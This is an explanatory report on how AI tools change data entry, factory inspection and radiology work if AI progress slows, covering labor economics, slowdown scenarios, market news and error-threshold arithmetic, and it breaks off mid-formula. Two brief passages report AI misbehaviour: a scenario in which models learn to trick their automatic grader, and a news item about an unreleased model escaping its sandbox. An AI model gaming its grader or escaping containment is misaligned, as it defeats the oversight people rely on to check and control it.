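# Data entry, quality inspection and medical image reading: what AI automation does to the work if AI progress slows

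## The three kinds of work and the tools used in them

In data entry, quality inspection and medical image reading, a person looks at something, judges what is there and records the result. A data entry clerk copies the contents of documents into a database. A quality inspector compares manufactured parts with their specification. A radiologist, a physician who specializes in medical images, checks scans for signs of injury or disease. Companies and hospitals already use narrow tools for some of this work, meaning software built for one kind of task, such as pulling the total from an invoice or flagging scratches on a part. General-purpose models, which handle many kinds of task without being built for any particular one, increasingly do the same work.

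As of December 2026, AI capabilities are still rising fast. A slowdown, meaning a marked fall in the pace of capability gains, investment, releases or adoption, is hypothetical. Considering one helps separate what existing tools do to these jobs from what people expect later tools to do.

### A working day in each job

A data entry clerk, or "keyer" in US statistics, works through a queue of documents. For a supplier's invoice, the clerk finds the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date and the amount due, types each into its field and checks that the lines add up to the total. Singulariki, a website with occupational data, also lists canceled checks, sales reports and bills among the documents clerks handle. If a digit is smudged or an order number is missing, the clerk has to look something up or ask someone who knows the account. Where mistakes are expensive, a second clerk may key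 the same document again so that software can compare the two versions. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data for Occupations Not Covered in Detail*, a new keyer typically needs a high school diploma and a short period of training on the job.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors*, an inspector reads the blueprint, then measures parts with a caliper or micrometer or, more often now, with electronic equipment such as a 3D scanner. The inspector also checks materials by sight, sound or feel for defects such as cuts, missing pieces or crooked seams, and removes bad parts from the line. The inspector then records the results, tells a supervisor about defects and helps work out what is causing them. In some plants an automated vision system examines the products, and the inspector checks the equipment, reviews its output and pulls products at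 random to check. Inspectors on a production line may stand for most of a shift, wear ear plugs and sometimes work at night. Training takes between a month and a year.

A diagnostic radiologist works from a list of scans. For each one, the radiologist reads the referring doctor's question, compares the images with any earlier ones of the same patient, and dictates a report on what they show and what treatment or further test makes sense. A CT scan, which images the body in slices, can run to hundreds of images. If a scan shows a bleed in the brain, the radiologist reports it by phone immediately. Radiologists also do a good deal of work away from the images, and an occupational profile from Arizona State University includes instructing staff in how to position patients, enforcing protection standards and coordinating with the rest of the hospital. Interventional radiologists also treat patients,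 using minimally invasive techniques. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, doctors usually complete a bachelor's degree, four years of medical school and three to nine years of further training, depending on the specialty.

The latest official figures for the three occupations, against a median of $50,980 for all US workers, are:

| US occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, May 2025 |
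| --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | $41,340 |
| Quality control inspectors | 602,000 | $48,570 |
| Radiologists | 28,700 | $420,860 |

Multiplying jobs by median pay gives a very rough annual wage bill of about $5 billion for data entry keyers, $29 billion for inspectors and $12 billion for radiologists. Radiologists hold the fewest jobs of the three groups, but their wage bill is more than twice that of the keyers.

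Two of these numbers are uncertain. Data USA's *Data entry keyers* lists 287,688 keyers in 2024, more than double the official count. The most likely reason is that the official count relies on employers' descriptions of their staff, while Data USA uses a census survey in which people describe their own jobs. The pay figure for radiologists is probably too low. According to the technical notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the wage survey leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, overtime and some bonuses. Many radiologists are partners in their practices. A survey by the medical site Medscape, reported in Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, covered only about 177 radiologists, and its figure is an average, which a few very high earners can pull up. The true median may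 well lie between the two pay figures.

### How the tools work

Most current tools for all three jobs use neural networks. A neural network is a web of simple computing units whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers. Training means feeding the network examples along with the right answers and adjusting the numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (National Academies, 2025) describes a network that researchers trained on more than 100,000 images of skin blemishes, each labeled cancerous or noncancerous. Training is expensive, but running the finished network on one more image costs much less.

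Optical character recognition turns a picture of text into text. The software straightens the page, finds the lines and works out which letters and digits the dark shapes most likely form. Early programs compared each shape with stored patterns, which worked for clean print. Today's neural networks handle bad copies and handwriting much better. The output is still only a string of characters, so document extraction software then identifies which part is the invoice number and which is the amount due. Older extractors use a template for each supplier's layout and fail when the supplier redesigns the form. Newer ones learn from large collections of labelled documents and use both the wording and its position on the page. Typically the software gives every field a confidence score, and the company picks a cutoff. Fields that score above it go straight into the database, and the rest go to a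 clerk.

Factory inspection uses a camera, a lamp and usually a fixture that brings every part to the same position. Older machine vision applies hand-written rules, such as "reject the part if these two edges are more than 20.1 millimeters apart." Such rules catch a hole in the wrong place but do badly with scratches on shiny metal, because no one can list in advance every shape a scratch might take. To build a trained defect detector, engineers collect pictures of good and bad parts, mark the defects and train a network to score new pictures for defects. Good factories produce few bad parts, so engineers train some detectors on good parts alone, and these flag anything unusual. A part whose score exceeds the cutoff leaves the line or goes to a person for a second look. A stricter cutoff reduces misses (defects that pass unflagged) but produces more false alarms (good parts that the tool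 flags as bad).

An image classifier for radiology works on the same principle. Developers train a network on past scans whose findings are known from radiologists' reports or a later biopsy. The network then scores new scans for a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung, and often outlines the suspicious area. The hospital can choose to move high-scoring scans to the top of the worklist or show the outline to the radiologist as a kind of second opinion. A tool built for one finding does not detect others, so a classifier for lung nodules will not flag a broken rib in the same image.

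The general-purpose models of 2026 can do some of the same tasks as each of these tools because they accept images as well as text. An employer can give such a model a photographed invoice and ask for the supplier, date and total in a fixed format, without providing a template or labelled examples. The same model can describe a scratch in a photo of a part or comment on a chest X-ray. A vendor can also make a general-purpose model more like a narrow tool by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples from one field.

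The overlap is easiest to see in data entry. Anthropic's 2026 analysis of how people use its Claude models found substantial automation of data entry keyers' main task, reading source documents and entering the data. On a fast production line, a small dedicated detector still has the advantage of answering in milliseconds at almost no cost. Medical software generally needs a regulator's clearance for a stated use. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* adds that even a ready-made general vision model needs customizing for each application, which costs money. The paper uses 2022 wages and systems older than today's models, so its numbers are probably more out of date than its basic point.

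### Routine tasks, and skills nobody could write down

Labor economics offers the standard explanation of why software reached the clerk's work decades before the radiologist's. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if machines can do it by "following explicit programmed rules," regardless of how dull or frequent the task is. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense. Driving through city traffic is not, even though millions of people do it every day without much thought, because nobody in 2003 could set down the rules well enough to program them. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this difficulty: "We can know more than we can tell."

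Data entry fits the definition of routine work well. Record-keeping and transcribing data from office records on a billing machine are both among the paper's standard examples. An instruction like "copy what is in box 7 into field 7" needs little change to become a program. The keying was always routine, but some of the reading was not, and the paper gives the example of deciphering scrawled handwriting on a check.

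Inspection is only partly routine. Autor and colleagues class measuring bottles with gauges and micrometers as routine work, and inspecting flat glass and compiling the defect data as nonroutine analytic work. The second label reflects arithmetic more than eyesight, because they measured a job's analytic content by the mathematics it requires. Still, a split of this sort seems right. Checking a diameter against a tolerance means comparing two numbers, whereas deciding whether a faint mark on a car door would bother a buyer takes judgment, as does testing a food for taste or texture. Factories can also make some checks more routine. Autor and colleagues cite an observation by Herbert Simon, an early AI researcher, that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. When a lamp and a fixture present every part in the same way, some visual checks become simple enough for hand-written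 rules.

Reading scans is part of medical diagnosis, which the paper lists as a nonroutine task. For such tasks, it predicted that computers would make people more productive instead of replacing them. A radiologist can point to the tumor in an image but can't write a procedure that would find the tumor in the next patient's image from the brightness of its pixels. Early AI researchers tried to write vision programs by hand, and the National Academies note that it is hard even to program a computer to tell animals apart in photos.

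Machine learning got around the problem. The radiologist who can't state the rule can still label scans, and a network trained on enough labelled scans can be accurate without anyone stating the rule. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor describes this as inferring "the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand." The 2003 paper mentioned neural networks only in a footnote, as software under development that had played little part in the computer revolution so far. By 2018, according to the National Academies, trained systems had near-human abilities in image classification.

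The routine/nonroutine line is therefore still a good guide to what ordinary software can do, but no longer to what machines can do at all. *LAIbor Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), uses the underlying contrast between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing. For a nonroutine task, the practical issues are whether enough reliably labeled examples exist and how often the trained system is wrong.

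### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A job is a bundle of tasks. Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, gives the example of writing a research paper. Computers took over the calculations, proofreading and distribution, while people continued to lead the team and frame the hypotheses. The three occupations here differ a lot in how much of the job the automated task makes up. Keying is nearly all of a keyer's job, but scoring a scan for one disease is only a fraction of one of a radiologist's many tasks. The usual result is therefore partial automation, in which the tool does part of a task and people do the rest.

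A machine can displace workers without matching everything they do. Autor and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which took over many of the bank teller's functions although they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation. Losing some tasks to a machine can also affect the people in a job in different ways. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. For inventory clerks, wages fell 13% while employment grew by 175%. The other occupation became more selective and better paid.

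Researchers call a task "exposed" to AI if it is technically possible for AI to do it, whatever the cost. In the Brookings analysis, 36% of US jobs outside farming have at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8% have one that would be worth automating at the estimated prices.

Definitions of exposure also vary, which matters when comparing figures. Anthropic starts from a scale by Eloundou and colleagues (2023), on which a task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least double the speed of the work. By that standard, about 90% of office and administrative work is exposed. Anthropic then looks at how people use Claude. A task counts as covered once it shows enough work-related use, with half weight where Claude only assists, and a job's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Data entry keyers score 67%,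 among the highest of any occupation. A task can pass the threshold while most clerks still do it by hand, so this score does not mean that Claude does two thirds of the country's data entry. Some exposed tasks show no use. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, missing software connections and the need for a human check can all limit use.

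Job forecasts based on exposure have a poor record. In 2017 Frey and Osborne put the probability of computerization at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. According to the National Academies, US employment in these services grew by 19% over the next seven years. The count seems to cover firms that sell such services, so it would miss a bookkeeper employed by, say, a furniture maker, and it can't show that bookkeeping as an occupation avoided job losses. Still, the growth is far from what a 97% probability would suggest.

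## What might slow down, and what each kind of slowdown changes

A slowdown in AI could mean at least four things, any of which can happen without the others. Capabilities could level off, so that next year's models are hardly better than this year's. Investors could cut spending on AI after a fall in the markets. Safety rules or laws could hold back the release of models that already exist. Or employers could be slow to adopt AI.

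Take a food wholesaler with five clerks who enter invoices. Whether it buys an extraction tool depends on how accurate the tool is, what it costs, whether anyone will sell it, whether the wholesaler can borrow the money to install it, and whether the managers trust the output enough to let it through unchecked. The most likely first effects of each slowdown, inferred from how such a purchase works, are:

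| What slows | Accuracy | Price | Availability | Credit | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Stops rising | Can keep falling | Same | Same | Can catch up |
| Investment | Same for existing tools | Could go either way | Some vendors may close | Tightens | Little direct effect |
| Releases | Stops rising for buyers | Little direct effect | Newest models late or rationed | Same | Could go either way |
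| Adoption | Same | Same at first | Same | Same | Low or slow to build |

If capabilities level off, the wholesaler's tool doesn't get worse. It may well get cheaper, because developers can still use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Managers also get more time to see how often the tool is wrong. A plateau could even speed up adoption in some firms, because employers would have less reason to wait for a better tool.

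A fall in investment affects credit first. The wholesaler may be unable to borrow for a new system, however good the system is. The effect on price is harder to predict. A vendor that has been selling below cost may have to charge more when it loses funding, but a building boom can also leave behind cheap computing capacity. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, points to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and the networks were used.

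When releases are held back, the wholesaler can keep using what it has but can't buy the newest model. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. A shortage of computing power can also limit access. OpenAI temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing subscribers, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. To a buyer, a release slowdown looks much like a capability plateau, but better models already exist, and several years' worth of improvement could arrive at once if the restrictions end.

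The recent restrictions stem largely from concern about hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Reading invoices doesn't require hacking ability, so rules of this kind probably wouldn't cover narrow tools. They might still cover general-purpose models, since the model that is best at reading bad handwriting may also be the best at breaking into networks.

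Adoption can be slow without any change in the technology. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, note that Goldman Sachs has barred staff who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools because of concerns about risk, expense and productivity. The tools were on sale, and the firm could presumably afford them.

### Three scenarios with slower progress

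The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, contains five scenarios for policymakers to test their plans against. In two of them, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier," a market correction occurs in 2028 and AI progress slows after that year. The Office scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, and both of these get the lowest score for capability. Even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

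Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe nearly identical AI capabilities in 2030. In both, AI writes almost all code and handles many digital workflows as well as people do, but it still occasionally needs a person to step in, and skilled people remain better at open-ended work. Yet Slow Burn scores 1 on both adoption and labor displacement, while Open Frontier scores 3.

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows because of too little computing power, the limits of current model designs and a shortage of good data for many specialized tasks. After the correction, UK credit and business investment shrink and many start-ups collapse, but the country avoids a recession. Companies use AI widely but give it little access or autonomy because they doubt its reliability, worry about legal liability and face considerable public opposition. Job losses are mostly confined to the most junior and "execution-oriented"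 roles, and some firms only reduce hiring.

In Open Frontier, the cause is a geopolitical conflict that disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce. Businesses respond by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These need less computing power and are good enough for most applications. The switch reduces the value of the leading AI developers and triggers the market correction, and investment falls. Firms adapt the open models at minimal cost and often let them act with significant autonomy. Many companies in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

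The difference in outcomes seems to depend most on how much employers let the software do without a person checking. In the wholesaler's terms, that is mainly trust, along with the legal and organizational obstacles that keep people in the process. Price can't be the whole explanation, because Slow Burn also has strong price competition, affordable AI and a narrower gap between open and closed models. Safety doesn't explain the difference either, because Open Frontier has the worse security score (2 against 4) but higher adoption.

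The difference in displacement is also partly an assumption. When the Office updated its method, it separated displacement from adoption to distinguish what AI does to jobs from how widely people use it. It then made AI primarily complementary to workers in Slow Burn and often a substitute for them in Open Frontier, a contrast that didn't come from an economic model. The two scenarios show that similar technology could plausibly lead to quite different job losses, but not how many jobs depend on the difference.

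Data entry keyers look vulnerable in both scenarios because they resemble the junior, execution-oriented staff who lose work even in Slow Burn. There is little displacement in the health sector in either scenario. The Office does not discuss factory inspectors specifically, but in both scenarios AI-guided robots can do repetitive, precise tasks in controlled places such as factories by 2030. Those tasks might include placing parts in front of an inspection camera.

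*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes an earlier slowdown. In its "Plateau" scenario, which begins in mid-2025, developers run out of high-quality data from the internet. They turn to training by trial and error with automatic grading, but the models often learn to trick the grader instead of mastering the task. Funding for large data centers dries up. By late 2026 progress has largely flattened, though distillation continues to shrink capable models until they run on phones and laptops. Adoption continues, and some companies automate repetitive form-checking.

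The scenario then has two endings, which depend on a training run that the leading developer starts in early 2027 with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In the ending called "A bright winter," the result is only modestly better, AI stocks plunge, and many start-ups fold or turn to consulting. Open-source models keep prices low. Most people have time to adapt, and doctors use AI for diagnosis where the law allows it and learn to cross-check its recommendations. By 2029 AI is cheap and ordinary. In the other ending, the training run succeeds and the plateau ends within months.

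"A bright winter" combines the disappointing technology of Slow Burn with the cheap, widely available models of Open Frontier. It is more cheerful than either, partly because CFG says little in it about who loses work. Its account of diagnosis is still a useful example of partial automation spreading after capabilities have stopped improving much. The alternative ending is a reminder that a plateau may be temporary. The Government Office for Science likewise warns that slower progress could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later.

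None of these scenarios comes with a probability. The Office explicitly left likelihoods out of its report, and CFG chose its scenarios partly because they were thought-provoking and diverse. So neither set of scenarios is evidence that a slowdown is likely.

### Where things stand in December 2026

CFG's plateau has not arrived on schedule. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, an early "reasoning" model, which scores about 137. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

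Testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points to the same conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Neither result is directly about data entry, quality inspection or medical image reading, but a general capability slowdown would probably show up in one of these results.

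Safety concerns have slowed some releases. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause included the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation for its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1. Both pauses were short, but in November OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

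Longer restraints are under discussion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic on December 4, though he sees drawbacks in Pachocki's proposed measure, how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If such limits took effect, the slowdown would be deliberate and would affect both capabilities and releases.

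The financial news is worse. On November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%. Voters had backed restrictions on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Mollman (2026) notes in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. Later that month the index lost 10% in a week, which Croucher calls its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Technology shares fell again on December 4, after reports of weak sales at OpenAI and a late regulatory filing at the chipmaker Nvidia.

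MacCarthy and Klaus doubt that the elections were the main cause. AI stocks were already falling in October, after the advisory firm Gartner estimated that through 2030 the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The cause matters for a forecast because a political obstacle to building in Texas might send data centers abroad, whereas a lack of paying customers would reduce the number worth building anywhere.

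A fall in share prices does not yet mean a fall in investment. On the day of the November 5 sell-off, the analyst Dan Ives still expected large technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027, with slower growth into 2028. Oreskovic (2026), who quotes him in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, describes Ives as usually bullish, so his figure may be high. Ives also predicted that at least 10% of the AI data centers planned in the US would be canceled.

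How companies pay for the spending may be a bigger weakness than the amount. Most of the largest US cloud companies now spend more cash than their operations bring in and increasingly borrow the difference, according to European Central Bank findings that Croucher reports. If lenders lose confidence, the trouble could spread beyond shareholders and make credit harder for ordinary employers to get. The consultancy Capital Economics thinks a fall in AI investment could slow US growth but probably would not cause a recession if demand for AI services holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*.

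Demand is now less certain than it was in the summer. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from about 144% the quarter before, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Growth of 47% in a quarter would still be fast in most other industries. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a yearly projection from recent sales, was about $50 billion at the end of November, reportedly much the same as two months earlier. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more. OpenAI has also reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, though a source quoted by CNBC said it still considered the broader trend strong.

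Flat revenue at one developer doesn't prove that employers are automating less. MacCarthy and Klaus observe that companies are moving from expensive frontier models to open-weight ones, and are using software that sends each task to a suitable model. A wholesaler that switched its invoices to a free model would reduce its AI supplier's revenue while automating just as much work. Open Frontier involves the same mechanism on a larger scale. Distinguishing it from slow adoption would require figures on how much work AI does, because revenue is a poor proxy for that when prices are changing.

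### Whether today's tools are already good enough

A capability slowdown would matter little to these three occupations if existing tools could already do most of the work that AI is ever going to take. MacCarthy and Klaus claim more broadly that existing models are capable enough for "almost all normal business uses." Their evidence is that spending on Fable 5, at the time Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. This is weak support, since customers may avoid an expensive model even if a cheaper one makes more mistakes than they would like.

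They also cite a Bank of England estimate that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. That fits the view that firms are slow to use good tools, but it would fit equally well if the tools weren't good enough.

The evidence for the claim is better in data entry. Anthropic's usage data already show substantial automation of the keyer's main task, and most of the remaining obstacles to reading a clean, typed invoice involve cost and connecting the software. Much of the headline progress in AI is also irrelevant to keyers, because their tasks are short and their employers want fewer errors. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But that measure requires success only about half the time, and an invoice reader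 with that success rate would be useless.

Fewer errors can matter a great deal to the clerks who remain. Suppose the wholesaler receives 10,000 invoices a month and its tool processes 80% of them with no person looking at them (its untouched rate). The clerks handle the other 2,000. If a better model raises the untouched rate to 90%, they handle 1,000, which halves their work if each of these invoices takes about the same time. If capabilities had leveled off at 80%, that work would have stayed with the clerks. A tool can therefore be worth buying well before it is so good that further progress doesn't matter.

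The wholesaler could still raise the rate without a better model. It could ask suppliers for electronic invoices or connect the tool to its order records so the software can look up a missing number. The Office says more generally that companies can gain from new ways of integrating AI into products and work, even with much slower progress.

In factory inspection, the claim is about half right. Existing detectors can find many kinds of defect, and Brookings found that computer vision could do more tasks than were worth automating, which suggests that cost is often the obstacle. But cost depends partly on capability. A general-purpose model that reliably recognized defects from a written description would save much of the work of setting up a detector for each product. If capabilities leveled off before such a model existed, small factories that make many different parts would keep paying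 for setup or keep their inspectors.

The claim is weakest for radiology. Even a perfect classifier for one finding leaves most of the reading to the radiologist. Automating the whole reading would require a system that is reliable on both common and rare findings, and probably more capable than current single-purpose tools. A capability slowdown would therefore delay more change in radiology than in data entry from clean invoices.

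## Deciding which tasks a tool can take over

An employer can use four steps to decide how much of a job to give to a tool. It splits the job into tasks, sets the highest acceptable error rate for each task, tests the tool on the employer's own documents, parts or scans, and chooses a confidence threshold below which items go to people. The last step would matter most if AI progress slowed, because an employer can adjust the threshold without waiting for a better model.

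### Splitting the job and setting a tolerable error rate

At the food wholesaler, keying an invoice, finding a missing order number and calling the supplier about a price that looks wrong are separate tasks. Splitting the work further, down to single fields, often helps because a tool may be reliable on one field and poor on another.

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now in government use in Bangladesh. A small model drafts the contents of each handwritten page, and staff check the draft instead of typing the page themselves. An index page holds a record number, a list of plot numbers and five location fields, such as the village and district. When the model read all of these, it got 7.6% of pages completely right, because clerks had often written the location inconsistently or left it out. But the location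 is the same throughout a register, and the office knows which register it is scanning. Once the system took the location from a catalogue, 86.8% of pages were completely right, with no improvement in the model.

The tolerable error rate depends on what an error does. One wrong digit in a plot number attaches land to the wrong record, while a small spelling mistake in an address may do no harm. In radiology, the harm from a missed finding also depends on how the hospital uses the tool. If a classifier only reorders the worklist and misses a brain bleed, the radiologist still reads the scan, but later than is ideal. If the hospital lets the tool clear scans that no radiologist reads, the bleed may go undetected.

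When the cost of an error is known, it is easy to work out whether a check is worth paying for. Suppose a check costs 50 cents and an error costs $50 to fix later. A check that always finds the error pays for itself when the chance of an error is above 1%. If it finds only half of the errors, the chance has to be above 2%. Harm to a patient is much harder to price, so a hospital may have to start from a fixed limit on errors instead.

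The error rate of the current staff is a useful benchmark for a tool. In a small timing test by Munim and colleagues, operators got every content field right on 56 of 60 index pages that they typed by hand and on 59 of 60 that they checked from drafts. The difference is too small to show that drafts are more accurate, but the errors in the typed pages show that a tool can match a typist without being perfect.

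### Measuring the tool on the site's own material

A vendor measures accuracy on its own test material, which may be cleaner than what the wholesaler receives. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, ran a test that is a good model for a local one. They picked 200 patients at random from 5,777 who had filled in two questionnaires, processed the forms with a scanning system and with single and double manual entry, and counted the correct entries by question and by form. Random selection matters because staff who pick "typical" forms may leave out the smudged ones.

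A tool's average accuracy can hide large differences between sources of documents. Pages from one village share handwriting, so Munim and colleagues tested their model only on villages that it had not seen in training. Its average score per field ranged from 81.7% to 99.4% across the villages, though the lowest figure came from a village with only 18 pages. The wholesaler could likewise test its tool on suppliers whose invoices were not used in training. If the same supplier's invoices appear in both training and testing, the test will probably overstate the tool's accuracy.

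The test also needs a reliable answer key. Double entry, with a third person settling differences, is far better at removing errors than checking by eye, according to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*. Double entry is expensive, but the test requires it only for a sample.

Rare defects require a larger test. If 1% of parts are defective, a random sample of 200 will contain about two defective ones, too few to estimate how often the tool misses a defect, so the factory has to collect defective parts on purpose. Even with 100 of them, a tool that catches 98 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%, at the 95% confidence level. The factory also has to repeat the test from time to time, since products and cameras change.

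Accuracy per form can be much lower than accuracy per field. If a tool reads each field correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that it reads a whole 20-field form correctly is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Of 10,000 such forms, about 1,800 would contain at least one error.

Real errors often cluster, which leaves more forms fully correct than if the errors were independent. The 10,000 forms contain about 2,000 wrong fields however the errors are spread. If no form had more than one, 80% of the forms would be fully correct, and if the errors completely filled 100 unreadable forms, 99% would be. At one site in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, clerks made errors in 1.5% of the values they keyed, and 44% of the records had at least one error. Each record held about 1,000 values, so if the errors had been independent, practically every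 record would have had at least one. In the Bangladeshi index pages, however, errors are nearly independent. The model reads the record number correctly on 95.0% of pages and the plot list on 90.9%. With independent errors, 86.4% of pages would be fully correct, and the actual figure is 86.8%. Counting fully correct forms directly is safer than calculating their number from the field accuracy.

### Choosing the threshold

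A confidence score is useful only if wrong answers tend to get low scores. The Bangladeshi model writes out a number piece by piece and assigns a probability to each piece. Munim and colleagues found that the lowest of these probabilities works well as a score. A randomly chosen correctly read page scored higher than a randomly chosen misread one about 95% of the time. When the score was the first piece's probability, this happened only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, because the misread digit is often not the first.

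The system's developers set the threshold at 0.99. About 53% of index pages passed, and 99.3% of those were completely right. For pages that pass, a reviewer quickly checks the values and confirms them with one key. For all others, the reviewer checks every field in full. A person looks at every page, so the untouched rate is zero. A business with less at stake might accept the high-scoring pages without review.

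One way to set a threshold is to choose an acceptable error rate first. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a method for financial documents that uses held-out documents to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted fields within a limit set by the operator, say 1%. The employer then has to test that threshold on other documents. In tests by Munim and colleagues, the lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one group of villages was 0.965. On the test villages, it passed 70% of pages, but only 98.7% of those were right. A threshold of 0.989, chosen with a margin for statistical error, passed 54.5% of pages at 99.2% accuracy. No threshold they tried reached 99% in every village while passing a useful share of pages, so they suggest starting with a strict threshold in a new village and auditing the pages that pass.

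A high accuracy figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of items it covers. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a model for hospital records that was right 35% of the time overall. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, its accuracy rose to 98.6%, but fewer than one case in 100 met the threshold.

A threshold can also be too strict. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a network that classifies surface defects made only two errors on 270 test images. With a threshold of 0.90, people would have had to check 237 images, or 88% of the total, to find both errors. A threshold of 0.60 would also have caught both while sending people only 14 images. Two errors are too few to justify adopting that threshold, but the difference between 14 and 237 images is large enough to justify a bigger test.

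Some systems use two thresholds. The software accepts items that score above the upper one, rejects items that score below the lower one and sends those in between to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) lists industrial inspection and the sorting of medical images among the possible uses.

### Why most alarms are false when defects are rare

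Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective. The tool catches 98% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective parts | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Good parts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 593 | 9,407 | 10,000 |

People recheck 593 parts instead of 10,000, and two defective parts pass. Of the 593 alarms, 98 are real, or about one in six. The rest are false because the tool wrongly flags a small fraction of good parts, and there are 99 times as many good parts as defective ones. If only 10 parts in 10,000 were defective, about one in 52 of the same tool's alarms would be real.

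This tool is 95% accurate overall. A tool that never flagged anything would score 99% on the same parts but catch no defects, so a buyer should ask for the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a less sensitive setting catches 90% of the defects and flags only 1% of the good parts, people would recheck 189 parts, and about half of the alarms would be real. The factory would save 404 rechecks but let through eight more defective parts, 10 instead of two. That is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs less than about 50 rechecks, which may be true for a scratched lid but surely isn't for a cracked brake part.

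An automated check can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact on data*, an electronic check flagged 416 ages in a questionnaire database as suspicious. Only 11 were real mistakes, so about 97% of the alarms were false. But the researchers found just one mistake among 800 questionnaires picked at random, which means a flagged age was roughly 20 times as likely to be wrong as a random one. This ratio is imprecise because it rests on a single mistake in the random sample.

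### When checking costs as much as doing

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a formula for deciding whether to hand over a task. Let W be the cost of doing the task by hand, A the cost of running the tool, V the cost of the check, p the chance that the tool is right and f the share of its errors that the check finds. Handing over the task then costs

A + V + (1 − p) × f × W,

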